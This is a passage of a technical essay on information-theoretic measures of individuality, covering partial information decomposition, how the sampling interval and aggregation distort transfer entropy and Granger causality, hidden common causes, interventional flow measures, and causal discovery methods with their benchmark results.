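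In a deterministic system, all the uncertainty comes from the starting state, so A\* can be 0 or the highest possible value, depending on the probabilities assigned to that state. For example, a clock hand that moves one place around a twelve-hour dial at every step has an A\* of log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, if every starting position is equally likely. For someone who knows the starting position, every later position is certain and A\* is 0.

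A history that happened only once, such as the growth of one particular colony, provides no frequencies for estimating the probabilities of alternative histories. The investigator has to take those probabilities from a model, similar cases or personal judgement. Algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, does not require probabilities, but it is a different quantity.

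### Dividing up the information

Krakauer and colleagues divide the predictability of the system's next state into four parts: system-only, environment-only, shared and complementary. Williams and Beer introduced this method, *partial information decomposition*, in 2010. Ordinary information theory provides only three equations for the four parts, so even with a complete probability model, researchers must choose a definition for one part before they can calculate the others.

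The standard test case is the two-bit copy. A system starts with a memory bit and a blank sensor, and its environment is one bit. The memory bit and the environment bit are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At the next step, the system holds its old memory bit and a copy of the environment bit. Three definitions of shared information divide the 2 bits of predictability as follows.

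| Definition of shared information | Shared | System only | Environment only | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Measures with the "identity property" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

A\*, A and nC are each 1 bit in every row, and only the interpretation changes. Krakauer and colleagues associate shared information with adaptation, information unique to the system with its own memory, and complementary information with regulation. This system has adapted and has no memory of its own under Williams and Beer's definition, but it has a memory and has not adapted under a definition with the identity property.

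Williams and Beer calculate how much information each source gives about each possible next state, keep the smaller amount, and average over the states. Here each source raises the probability of the actual next state from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit, so the smaller amount is always 1 bit. Harder and colleagues objected that two sources can give the same amount of information without giving the same information, as here, where one coin reveals the memory bit and the other reveals the sensor bit. They proposed the identity property, which requires that if the target is a copy of both sources, the shared information equals the mutual information between the sources. For independent coins, this is 0.

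The objection that the two bits have nothing in common looks less decisive if the four next states are named A, B, C and D instead of 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the actual state is A. The memory bit rules out C and D, and the environment bit rules out B and D, so they have the exclusion of D in common. Ruling out D raises the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. This is the value of the shared-exclusions measure, which Matthias and colleagues interpret as the information in what two observers both know.

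A drawback of that interpretation is that shared information can be negative, because what two observers both know can be misleading. Suppose S and E are fair coins that both come up 0, and the next state is S XOR E, which is also 0. An observer of either coin knows that at least one coin is 0. That leaves three equally likely combinations, and only one of them makes the next state 0. The probability of the correct answer therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the shared information is −0.585 bits.

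Matthias and colleagues prove that no definition can meet all the demands, because some of them conflict. Suppose the sources are three bits, x, y and z = x XOR y, where x and y are fair coins, and the target is a copy of all three. Each source provides 1 bit about the target, but the target contains only 2 bits, so if no part can be negative, at least two of the sources must share information. Yet any two of the sources are independent and together determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of those two. The weaker form of the identity property, which covers only independent sources, then requires that they share nothing. Non-negative parts, invariance under relabelling and this weaker property are therefore incompatible for three or more sources. Rauh and colleagues had earlier proved a version with stronger assumptions.

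This conflict does not arise when the only sources are the system and its environment. A measure that Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014 satisfies all three demands for two sources. Three of the five researchers also worked on the 2020 theory of individuality. The conflict returns if an investigator splits the environment into several sources, such as separate species.

Another conflict arises even with two sources. Suppose a system's next state records S and whether S and E differ. We can calculate the information that S and E share about one component, then add what they share about the other once the first is known, but the total depends on which component comes first. Starting with S gives 0, because E is uninformative about S, and S adds nothing once its value is known. Starting with whether they differ gives 1 bit. Neither source alone predicts whether they differ, so the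 first step contributes 0, but once that is known, each source reveals S, which contributes 1 bit. Matthias and colleagues prove that no decomposition can have non-negative parts, obey this addition rule and be independent of the order of the components. Most candidate individuals have more than one variable, so this result is a practical limit on studying them one variable at a time.

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, review 19 measures and find no consensus on which is best. Thirteen meet the requirement that independent sources share no information in the two-bit copy, and six do not. Liardi and colleagues consider it natural to expect independent sources to supply only unique information in systems that change over time, where the sources are past states and the target is the joint future state. This expectation favours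 the thirteen measures for studying individuals, but the argument rests on the purpose of the measure and is not a proof.

The two groups disagree about which requirement to give up. Matthias and colleagues regard invariance under relabelling as the least negotiable, because an observer's uncertainty should not depend on how the possible outcomes are represented. Liardi and colleagues think relaxing it could be viable, since the intuition behind the identity property relies on how the target is built and not only on its probabilities. All 19 existing measures satisfy the invariance. Giving it up would make the amount of "adaptation" in a system depend on how the investigator writes down its states, which is not the case for A\*, A and nC.

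## What does the time step change?

A\*, A and nC compare two moments, so their values depend on how far apart those moments are. After k steps, the bit that flips with probability 0.1 at each step differs from its starting value with probability (1 − 0.8ᵏ)/2, which gets closer to 1/2 as k grows. A\* therefore falls from 0.531 bits at one step to 0.079 at five steps and 0.008 at ten, so the bit's degree of individuality varies with the time step even though the bit follows the same rule throughout.

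The curves of two candidates can cross. Suppose an instrument reads a bit that never changes, and each reading independently has a 20% chance of being wrong. Any two readings agree 68% of the time, whatever the interval between them, so A\* for the readings is 0.096 bits at every time step.

| Time step | A\* of the flipping bit | A\* of the noisy readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.912 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.096 |
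| 2 | 0.320 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.096 |

The flipping bit ranks as more of an individual than the noisy readings at time steps of one to four, but the noisy readings rank higher from five onwards. An investigator therefore has to specify a time step before ranking them.

The first row, which assumes that the bit can flip at any moment at a matching rate, illustrates a wider problem. Anything that takes time to change will hardly have changed after a short enough step, so A\* approaches its maximum for rocks, tornadoes and cells alike. We therefore can't use A\* to detect that an interval is too short, because A\* is highest when it is.

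A\* can also rise with the time step. Suppose two independent fair bits swap values at every step, and an investigator takes one as the system and the other as the environment. At a time step of one, A\* and A are both 0 and nC is 1 bit, as in a system that its environment drives completely. At a time step of two, each bit returns to its original value, so A\* and A are each 1 bit and nC is 0.

### Skipping steps

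An investigator can lengthen the time step of an existing record in two ways. *Subsampling* keeps only every k-th value, like reading a thermometer only at noon. *Temporal aggregation* replaces each run of k values with their sum or average, like reporting the mean temperature of each day. *Beauty and Ugliness of Aggregation over Time*, a survey, reports that neither method makes a stationary series non-stationary or a non-stationary series stationary. But the two methods give different information values. Suppose the next value of a quantity is 0.8 times its present value plus normally distributed noise, which gives an A\* of 0.737 bits. Keeping every second value lowers A\* to 0.380 bits, while averaging the values in pairs lowers it to 0.527 bits.

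Subsampling cannot open a system that is informationally closed. If nC is 0 at one step, the system's next state depends only on its present state, the state after that depends only on the next one, and so on, so nC is 0 at every multiple of the step. A boundary between an inside and an outside has no such protection. Consider a linear model in which the inside affects the boundary and the boundary affects the outside:

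insideₜ = 0.5 insideₜ₋₁ + noise

boundaryₜ = 0.5 boundaryₜ₋₁ + 0.5 insideₜ₋₁ + noise

outsideₜ = 0.5 outsideₜ₋₁ + 0.5 boundaryₜ₋₁ + noise

The coefficients form a transition matrix, whose square gives the two-step coefficients. Each cell of the table lists the one-step coefficient, then the two-step coefficient.

| Effect on | of the inside | of the boundary | of the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
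| boundary | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0 → 0 |
| outside | 0 → 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.25 |

At one step the inside has no direct effect on the outside, so the boundary screens one from the other. At two steps the coefficient for the inside's effect on the outside is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the inside acts on the boundary during the first step and the boundary acts on the outside during the second. An investigator who records only every second step misses the intermediate boundary value that carries this influence, so the inside appears to affect the outside directly, although all its influence still passes through the boundary. If the three noises are independent, normally distributed and equally strong, then for someone who knows the present boundary and outside, also knowing the present inside adds 0.036 bits to the prediction of the outside two steps later and nothing to the prediction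 one step later.

Barnett and Seth (2016) point out in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* that when only two variables are involved, a Granger-causal influence that is absent one step ahead is also absent at every longer range. If there is a third variable, an influence that is absent one step ahead can still appear later, because effects can travel through the third variable.

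A thicker boundary delays the inside's effect on the outside. If the influence must cross two layers, one step at a time, the inside first affects the outside after three steps. An investigator who records every second step will therefore find a good boundary as long as it includes both layers. The number of variables a boundary needs depends on how often the investigator records them.

In a linear model that runs in continuous time without delays, the boundary leaks at every time step, however short. The coefficient matrix of the sampled process is exp(AΔ), where A is the matrix of continuous influences and Δ is the step length. For short steps, direct effects shrink in proportion to the step, while effects through one intermediate variable shrink in proportion to its square. Recording ten times as often therefore reduces a direct link about tenfold and a false leak through one intermediate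 variable about a hundredfold, so investigators can use the difference to distinguish them if they can record faster.

The time step matters in the simulated ecosystem of Rajpal and colleagues, where each step is a whole generation. Many organisms reproduce and die within a generation, so one species can affect another through a third before the next step is recorded.

### A link that disappears

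Subsampling can also hide a real influence. Let x affect y in a model with two variables:

xₜ = a xₜ₋₁ + noise

yₜ = b yₜ₋₁ + c xₜ₋₁ + noise

Over two steps, x can affect y by two routes. In the first, x persists for one step and then acts on y, which contributes ac. In the second, x acts on y in the first step and y carries the effect forward, which contributes cb. The two-step coefficient is the sum, c(a + b), which is 0 when a = −b.

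With a = 0.5, b = −0.5, c = 1 and independent normal noises of equal strength, nC for y is 0.574 bits at one step, 0 at two steps and 0.023 bits at three. The two routes cancel at every even number of steps. An investigator who records every second value will conclude that y is informationally closed, but one who records every third value will find that x influences it.

Barnett and Seth use the same model, with x and y swapped, to show that one series can help predict a second series one step ahead but not two. Here the investigator keeps the full record and changes only how far ahead to predict, and the same cancellation occurs.

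Barnett and Seth also show that the cancellation depends on how y, the affected variable, is recorded. A filter mixes each value of a series with earlier ones, and it is *invertible* if the investigator can recover the original series. Applying an invertible filter to y leaves the one-step Granger causality unchanged. But it can change the value of b, and x then helps to predict y two steps ahead. They think this may affect functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygen that follow the underlying neural activity.

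### Averaging over steps

Averaging can make influence appear to run in the wrong direction. Suppose each day's value of x is 0.8 times the previous day's value plus normal noise, and y copies x's value from the day before. In the daily record, y adds nothing to the prediction of x, because today's y is yesterday's x, which doesn't help predict tomorrow's x once today's is known.

Now suppose the investigator has only two-day totals. The total of x for Monday and Tuesday does not show how much of it belongs to Tuesday, the day that best predicts Wednesday. The total of y for the same two days equals x on Sunday plus x on Monday, which helps the investigator estimate Monday's share, and so Tuesday's. Knowing the total of y adds 0.042 bits of information about the next total of x, and the investigator finds feedback from y to x that does not exist. Keeping every second day instead of totals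 would have given 0 bits, so in this example the false feedback comes from the aggregation and not from the longer step.

According to *The Granularity Paradox* (Moreira, 2026), the statisticians Tiao and Wei had shown by 1976 that aggregating two time series can make a one-way influence between them appear to run in both directions, because relations that are delayed at the fine scale become simultaneous at the coarse one. For boundary measures, this could make the environment appear to affect an individual when only the individual affects the environment, which would raise nC.

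### When an influence takes time

The models so far move in whole steps. Real influences have delays of their own, and the record may fit them badly. Barnett and Seth studied this with the simplest continuous-time model they could solve exactly. A fluctuating signal Y drives a signal X after a fixed delay τ:

dX(t) = −aX(t) dt + cY(t − τ) dt + noise

dY(t) = −bY(t) dt + noise

In Barnett and Seth's main example, Y influences X after a delay of 30 milliseconds. Without input, X and Y return towards zero with time constants of 5 and 6 milliseconds. Barnett and Seth first computed how much the complete past of Y improves the prediction of X a certain time ahead. The improvement starts at 0, rises in proportion to the prediction interval, flattens out, reaches its maximum just beyond 30 milliseconds and then decays exponentially. Because of this decay, recordings with a time step much longer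 than the delay lose nearly all evidence of the influence.

They then computed the Granger causality that remains when both signals are recorded at regular intervals. It follows the same broad curve but oscillates when the interval is shorter than the delay, with a pronounced dip between half the delay and the full delay. A recording interval of 20 milliseconds shows why the dip occurs. The most useful value of Y for predicting X 20 milliseconds ahead is the one from about 10 milliseconds ago, midway between two recorded values. In this model, values of Y 10 milliseconds apart have a correlation of only 0.19, so neither recorded value helps much. If X returns to zero quickly enough, the Granger causality almost vanishes in the dip.

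Since real recordings are finite, Barnett and Seth also calculated how often a standard statistical test would miss the influence in recordings of 0.5 to 8 seconds. They found sampling intervals at which detection fails ("black spots"), notably just below the delay, and others at which it peaks ("sweet spots"). For recordings of fixed duration, the best interval was well below the delay but not as short as possible, because very fast sampling makes each prediction so easy that Y adds little, and it requires estimating more coefficients to cover the same delay. Their simulations, with 10,000 runs for each interval, closely matched the calculations.

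This is strong evidence about one small model. Barnett and Seth expect similar effects in larger systems, though several different delays would probably blur the oscillations. They advise investigators to test a range of sampling rates. That is possible with electrical recordings of the brain, which often contain more than 1,000 values per second. It helps little with fMRI, which at the time took one measurement every 0.5 to 3 seconds, far longer than the 10 to 50 milliseconds that signals between neurons typically take.

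Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, found that results are similarly sensitive to how many past values a test includes. They simulated a signal that affects another about 50 samples later. Granger causality could not reliably detect the influence from fewer than 50 past values, and transfer entropy detected it only when the number of past values matched the delay. With just five past values, Granger causality worked best when the researchers kept only one sample in every 10 to 50, which brought the delay within those five values. The results of newer machine-learning methods also depended on both the number of past values and the sampling interval, and the best settings differed between methods.

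An investigator who knew the delay could choose the settings to suit it, but investigators usually have to discover the delay as well. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem gives the sampling rate needed to reconstruct a signal whose frequencies have an upper limit. Butler and colleagues consider what a corresponding rate for detecting causes would require, and conclude that it is not yet clear whether anyone can define one.

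### When the step shrinks to zero

Transfer entropy shrinks to zero as the time step does, so taking this limit does not avoid the need to choose a time step. Over a very short interval the target barely changes, so its own past predicts it almost perfectly and the source adds almost no information.

Spinney, Prokopenko and Lizier (2016), in *Transfer entropy in continuous time, with applications to jump and neural spiking processes*, therefore define a rate. They divide the transfer entropy for a step of length Δt by Δt and take the limit:

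transfer entropy rate = lim (1/Δt) × (transfer entropy over Δt), as Δt → 0

Dividing transfer entropy by the time step Δt gives a rate in bits or nats per second, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. If the process is stationary, multiplying this rate by a duration gives the total transfer over that period. They remark that researchers had generally overlooked the factor 1/Δt. Halving a chosen step also tests it. If a limiting rate exists and the step is fine enough to capture the interaction, the transfer entropy should roughly halve. A suitable step must pass this test, but an unsuitable one may pass it too.

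Barnett and Seth define a corresponding rate for Granger causality, which is proportional to transfer entropy when the variables are normally distributed. In their model with a delay, the rate is √(b² + c²) − b, or 0.042 nats per millisecond for the main example. The formula does not include the delay because the definition uses the complete continuous past.

Nobody has a complete continuous record of the past, and dividing time into very small bins soon becomes impractical. Spinney and colleagues consider two neurons whose last 200 milliseconds matter. If each 1-millisecond bin either contains a spike or does not, the two histories and one neuron's next bin have 2⁴⁰¹ possible combinations. Wider bins reduce this number but hide any interaction that takes less time than one bin.

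For events such as spikes, Spinney and colleagues avoid dividing time into bins. At each spike of the target neuron, they compare two estimates of its firing rate just before the spike, one based on the histories of both the source and the target and one based on the target's history alone. The transfer entropy rate is the sum, over all the target's spikes, of the logarithm of the first estimate divided by the second, all divided by the length of the recording. Silent periods also carry information, because the source can help predict that no spike will come, but their contribution averages to zero.

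Suppose a target fires 20 times per second while its source is active and 5 times per second otherwise. Suppose also that the source is active half the time and that the target's own history carries no information about the source. The target's average rate is 12.5 spikes per second, with 10 from the periods when the source is active and 2.5 from the rest. The transfer entropy rate is 10 ln(20/12.5) + 2.5 ln(5/12.5) = 2.41 nats per second.

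Dividing nC by the time step gives a rate that can be used in continuous time, since nC is the one-step transfer entropy from environment to system. This does not work for A\*. As the step shrinks, A\* for a single bit approaches the bit's full entropy instead of 0, so the rate grows without limit. An investigator who uses A\* still has to choose a time step or report A\* as a function of the time step.

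### Recovering the skipped steps

If the only available record is too coarse, it is generally not enough to work out what happened between the recorded moments. The tutorial *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) explains that modest subsampling can help by smoothing out irrelevant fluctuations, but too much compresses a delayed influence into a single time step, where its direction is hard to determine. It cites a 2016 proof that data sampled too slowly leave the causal structure underdetermined.

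Let a, b and c all be 0.5 in the model where x affects y. In a rival model all three are −0.5, so x lowers y instead of raising it. Squaring either transition matrix gives the same result, with coefficients of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed, a series containing only every second value has the same statistics in both models, and no amount of such data can show whether x raises or lowers y.

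Some evidence of a connection survives when the two routes from x to y cancel at two steps, because the parts of x and y that their past values fail to predict still have a correlation of 0.30. Barnett and Seth discuss *strong* Granger causality, which picks up such correlations because it also uses the source's value at the moment being predicted. According to work by Solo that they cite, subsampling preserves the presence or absence of strong causality, but not of ordinary Granger causality. However, the strong measure combines influence over time with simultaneous correlation, so it can indicate that x and y are connected without showing which affects which.

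Recovering more requires assumptions about the process. *P-Stationary Structural Equation Modeling* (Reiter, 2026) reviews several from earlier work. One group assumed that influences act at once or after a single fine time step, and that the noise is not normally distributed. The shape of the noise then provides information missing from the averages and correlations, although the two rival models above would still be indistinguishable if the noise were symmetric. Another approach uses two sampling rates. If at least one series is sampled at the true time scale and no effects are simultaneous, the correlations determine the coefficients of almost every linear model of this kind.

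Reiter's own method covers more general patterns of missing time points. Suppose u affects v, v affects w, and an investigator wants to measure the effect of v on w. The record of u is complete, but the records of v and w contain only every second value. No two recorded values of v and w are one step apart, so the investigator cannot compare v with w at that distance. But the investigator can compare each recorded value of v or w with values of u at any distance. Since u reaches w only through v, dividing the dependence between u and w by the dependence between u and v, frequency by frequency, gives the effect of v on w. Reiter proves a criterion for when such a calculation is possible, and gives an example in which no series has a complete record.

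The chain from u through v to w has the same form as the chain from an inside through a boundary to an outside. An investigator with a complete record of the inside could therefore use Reiter's method to measure how strongly the boundary affects the outside, even if the records of the boundary and the outside have gaps. The method assumes that the inside affects the outside only through the boundary, so it cannot test whether the boundary leaks.

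## Can a hidden common cause produce a false boundary?

A record can lack a whole variable as well as some time points. A missing variable is most misleading when it is a *hidden common cause*, one that influences two or more of the recorded variables. For example, one earthquake can shake two towns on the same morning, and two copies of an AI model may answer alike because they share weights. The towns don't affect each other, and neither do the copies.

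### Three wrong readings

Suppose Z is a fair coin that someone tosses afresh at every step. X takes the value of Z after one step, and Y takes it after two:

Xₙ₊₁ = Zₙ

Yₙ₊₂ = Zₙ

An investigator who records only X and Y will find that Y always equals X's value one step earlier. Y's own past does not help predict its next value, while X predicts it perfectly. The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore 1 bit, the maximum, even though X has no effect on Y. Similarly, a seismograph near an earthquake always moves before one farther away, but holding the first one's needle still would not stop the second from moving.

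With Y as the system and X as its environment, nC is 1 bit and A\* and A are both 0, the same values as for a system driven completely by its environment. If X lies inside a supposed boundary and Y outside, information appears to cross the boundary. To correct the error, the investigator has to record Z and use the previous toss, Zₙ₋₁, as well as the present one, because Yₙ₊₁ equals Zₙ₋₁ and Zₙ contains no information about it.

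A hidden cause can also conceal an influence. Let the next value of Y be X XOR Z, where Z is again a fair coin that nobody records. Z affects only Y, so it is a hidden cause but not a common one. Flipping X would always flip the next Y. Yet the next Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 0 and Y looks informationally closed. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a random bit of a key, works the same way. The coded text depends on every bit of the message but looks random to anyone without the key. If the investigator records Z and conditions on it, the transfer entropy is 1 bit. If Z stays hidden but is 1 only one time in ten, the transfer entropy is 0.531 bits, so the influence is completely concealed only when the hidden coin is fair.

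The most serious error a theory of individuality can make is to identify an individual where there is none. The system S that copies a slowly changing environment bit E at every step has an A\* of 0.870 bits, although S never affects its own future. When E is recorded, A is 0, which is at least a warning. If the investigator misses E and treats an unrelated coin as the environment, A rises to 0.870 bits and nC falls from 0.130 to 0. By all three measures, S then looks like a nearly perfect, closed individual. An image on a computer screen persists in the same way, because the computer redraws it many times a second, and painting over one frame would not change the next.

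The check for missing variables in the 2014 version of the theory does not catch this case. It tests whether earlier states improve the prediction, but S gives the previous value of E exactly, so older values add nothing. The problem is easier to detect when the copy is less accurate. If S miscopies E one time in ten, A\* falls to 0.295 bits, and the state before the present one adds 0.073 bits to the prediction, which shows that the record is incomplete.

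### Setting a variable instead of watching it

Setting X to a random value would expose the false flow, because Y would not respond. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani 2006; journal version 2008) builds a measure on this idea. Ay and Polani compare it to tracing a river's flow with a dye not normally found in the water. But information flows, unlike water flows, do not add up, so the effect of a signal injected into a system does not directly measure the flow in the undisturbed system. They therefore calculate the flow from a causal model, which specifies what affects each variable and with what probabilities. An intervention in the model replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

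The information flow from X to Y, with Z imposed, is

I(X → Y | do(Z)) = Σ p(z) p(x | do(z)) p(y | do(x, z)) log₂ [p(y | do(x, z)) / p̄(y | z)]

The sum runs over all values x, y and z. Here do(z) means that someone sets Z to z, and p̄(y | z) is the average of p(y | do(x, z)) over the values of x. The flow is the mutual information between X and Y when X is randomised, averaged over the imposed values of Z. If two bits record the same fair coin toss, their mutual information is 1 bit, but the flow between them is 0.

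In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two bits always differ and both switch at every step. Each bit might be copying the other, or each might be inverting itself. Both mechanisms produce the same recordings, and transfer entropy is 0 either way because each bit's own past already predicts it. The information flow between the bits is 1 bit if they copy each other and 0 if they invert themselves.

The example is awkward for the theory of individuality. If one bit is the system and the other is the environment, A\* is 1 bit and A and nC are 0 under either rule, but the system determines its own next state only if it inverts itself. Even with no hidden variables, no amount of observation can show which rule applies.

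James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, object to calling transfer entropy a flow even when the record is complete. In their first example, the next Y is X XOR Y, where X is a fresh coin flip. Transfer entropy assigns 1 bit to X, but the same reasoning starting from X would assign 1 bit to Y's own past. The next Y has only 1 bit of uncertainty, and it takes both variables to remove it. For this system A and nC are each 1 bit, so the two measures count a single bit twice. Conditional information also includes what two sources supply only together, and James and colleagues trace the error to the common misreading of it as just what remains after subtracting the third variable's influence.

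In their second example, two coins jointly determine a third variable, as in the concealed influence above. They accept that transfer entropy measures reduced uncertainty and object only to reading it as a mechanism. They also conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure has a similar fault, and the exclusive-or partly supports this. The flow from X to the next Y is 1 bit if the experimenter imposes Y and 0 otherwise. As *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) notes, the value depends on which other variables the experimenter imposes. An experimenter who randomises X while a fair coin Z stays hidden will therefore measure 0, just as an observer would. So intervention can't reveal an influence that such a coin conceals, although it can expose a false flow.

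### A causal version of A\*

Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, applies this reasoning to the measures of Krakauer and colleagues. They write that individuals "propagate" information, which Bourrat takes to mean that an earlier state of the system must help cause the later one. On this view, something passively rebuilt by its environment at each step is a reconstructed entity, not an individual. He expects Krakauer and colleagues to agree.

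He then asks which of their three measures fits that idea. He rejects nC as a measure of individuality because it relates the environment to the system, whereas individuality concerns only the system over time. A low nC does not indicate individuality either, since a system can be insensitive to its environment and its past can still be a poor predictor of its future. A coin tossed afresh at every step has an nC of 0, and a system that copies such a coin has the highest possible nC, but neither carries any information from one step to the next. Bourrat keeps nC as a measure of sensitivity to the environment, which seems the right use for it.

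A\* and A have a different defect. Mutual information measures association, and the environment may be a common cause of the system's successive states. Bourrat replaces A\* with

Â = I(Sₙ₊₁; Ŝₙ)

where the hat marks a state that someone has set from outside. For the false individual, Â is 0. Whatever value the experimenter gives S, the next value comes from E.

The table compares the measures for five one-bit systems, in bits. For Â, the experimenter sets S to 0 or 1 equally often.

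| How the system gets its next state | A\* | A | Â |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a slowly changing environment bit | 0.870 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its value, except for a random flip one time in ten; the environment is an unrelated coin | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Copies an environment bit that copies it in turn; the two always differ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverts itself, as does an environment bit that always differs from it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
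| Becomes 1 if its own value and a fresh environment coin differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bourrat argues that A corresponds to Â in the simple model of Krakauer and colleagues, because conditioning on the environment removes the only possible common cause. The last two rows are counterexamples, at least if "corresponds" means that the two values are equal. In the inverting system, S never varies once E is known, so A has no variation to measure. In the exclusive-or, A measures the information within each environment and then averages, while Â averages over the environments first, which cancels out the system's effect. Imposing the environment as well, as Ay and Polani's measure allows, gives 1 bit in both rows. This looks like a better fix than Â alone, if the investigator knows what to impose.

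Conditioning on everything in the environment can also remove some of the system's influence on itself. In Bourrat's model, one part of the environment affects the system, while another part carries the system's own influence back to it. For example, a beaver affects its own later condition partly by building a dam, so an investigator who holds the dam fixed will miss that influence. The correct adjustment conditions only on the first part, and telling the two parts apart requires a causal model. Bourrat finds it surprising that Krakauer and colleagues did not use a causal measure, since some of them had helped to develop such measures by 2008.

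Bourrat also applies Â to evolutionary transitions, in which individuals such as single cells come to form a larger individual. In one proposed route, outside conditions at first act as a scaffold that holds the collective together, and the collective later takes over that role. Bourrat's test requires that Â for the collective, divided by the entropy of its imposed states, be at least as high as the corresponding value for the original individuals before the transition. It also requires that Â vary little when someone changes the collective's environment. The second requirement is more informative because it separates a collective that sustains itself from one that depends on its scaffold. But someone must decide how much variation is acceptable, and Bourrat would also let the observer set a minimum entropy so that systems with very few states don't score well by default. He concedes that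 Â alone cannot distinguish an organism from half an organism.

### What the experimenter still has to choose

Intervening instead of observing still requires a probability model. Bourrat says in a footnote that the interventions might follow a uniform distribution, the population's own distribution or a "normal" range of values, depending on the purpose of the measure. For the earlier switch that is rarely on, Â is 0.719 bits with the uniform distribution and 0.323 bits with the long-run frequencies, the same values as A\*. Â also still depends on how the environment behaves. For the exclusive-or, it is 0 bits when the environment is a fresh coin and 1 bit when the environment is constant.

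Interventions can also make the result depend on situations that never arise. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, X and Y always match, and Z copies X. The flow from X to Z with Y imposed is 1 bit. If Z instead became random whenever X and Y differed, the flow would drop to 0.31 bits, even though every observation would stay the same because X and Y never differ.

Experiments that set one part of a system can give different results from experiments that set all of it. Suppose three bits always match, and at each step all three take the value of the majority. Setting one of them has no effect on the next state, because the other two still form a majority. An experimenter who can set only one bit at a time will therefore measure 0 bits of influence for each, while one who sets all three at random will measure 1 bit. Living things repair themselves in a similar way, so experiments on single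 parts may understate how far the whole determines its own future. But setting every part of a cell at random would almost certainly kill it. Setting a broad variable, such as the total population in the ecosystem model of Rajpal and colleagues, is also ambiguous. Adding 100 individuals of any species raises the total by 100, but different additions may have different effects, so "set the population to this value" does not describe a single experiment.

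*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects more generally that an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes flows in the undisturbed system. Interventional flows also need not obey the chain rule, so a theory that switched to interventions could no longer rely on splitting total predictability into A\* and nC. The paper proposes a causal measure that keeps the chain rule and does not require disturbing the system.

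### Methods that allow for hidden causes

Most investigators cannot set the state of a colony or an ecosystem at will, so they have to infer causes from recordings. The PC algorithm, an early method for this, starts by linking every pair of variables, then deletes a link when some set of other recorded variables makes the pair independent. Both the PC algorithm and PCMCI+, a popular version for time series, assume that no relevant variable is missing.

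*High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) drops that assumption. Its method, LPCMCI, returns a *partial ancestral graph*, which represents a set of causal graphs that fit the data equally well. An arrow from X to Y means X is a cause of Y, perhaps through other variables. A double-headed arrow means neither causes the other, which suggests a hidden common cause. A circle at one end of a link means the data don't determine whether that end should have an arrowhead.

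For the false flow, the right output is a link between X and Y with a circle at X and an arrowhead at Y. The arrowhead is at Y because an effect cannot precede its cause. The circle means that either X affects Y or something hidden affects both. More data on the same two variables would not remove the circle, but data on another influence on X might. For example, if X also depended on its own past, and that past did not help predict Y, then X could not be affecting Y.

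The method fails in the other two cases because it assumes *faithfulness*, the condition that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection. The fair coin Z makes X and the next Y independent although X affects Y, so LPCMCI would delete a real link. In the case of the false individual, perfect copying makes the past of S irrelevant to its next state once its present is known. The rules for placing arrowheads would then wrongly mark S as a cause of its own next state.

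The graph also depends on the time window, which is how far back the investigator looks. When every relevant variable is measured, the correct graph stays the same once the window covers the longest delay between cause and effect. Gerhardus and Runge point out that when some variables are hidden, widening the window can delete links that lie entirely within the old one, even with perfect statistics. They therefore call the window "more an analysis choice" than a setting to tune.

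Narrower assumptions about the hidden cause can give a more definite answer. The J-PCMCI+ method allows hidden influences that depend only on the time or only on the dataset. *Discovering causal relationships between time series with spatial structure* (2025) presents a method that allows hidden influences that are fixed functions of location, and conditions every test on location. Supple, Worthington and Swallow prove that this method finds the correct graph with unlimited data. The method requires the hidden influence to vary over larger distances than the recorded variables do, and nobody can check this without measuring the hidden influence.

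### Results in benchmarks

Researchers test these methods on simulated data, where they know the true links. *TimeGraph* (Ferdous, Hossain and Gani, 2025) used four variables and 500 time points. *LUCID* (Fesanghary, 2026) used ten families of simulations with different kinds of hidden cause. *Temporal Latent Variable Structural Causal Model for Causal Discovery under External Interferences* (2025) used simulated brain-imaging data. The table compares LPCMCI with PCMCI+ or its predecessor PCMCI, neither of which allows for hidden causes.

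| Test with hidden causes | Method | True links found | Reported links that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdous and colleagues: linear, normal noise | PCMCI+ | 67% | 50% |
| | LPCMCI | 100% | 25% |
| Ferdous and colleagues: nonlinear, with trend and seasons | PCMCI+ | 33% | 79% |
| | LPCMCI | 11% | 93% |
| Simulated brain imaging, one hidden variable | PCMCI | 75% | 81% |
| | LPCMCI | 23% | 61% |
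| Fesanghary: ten families (nine for LPCMCI) | PCMCI+ | 64% | 78% |
| | LPCMCI | 67% | 77% |

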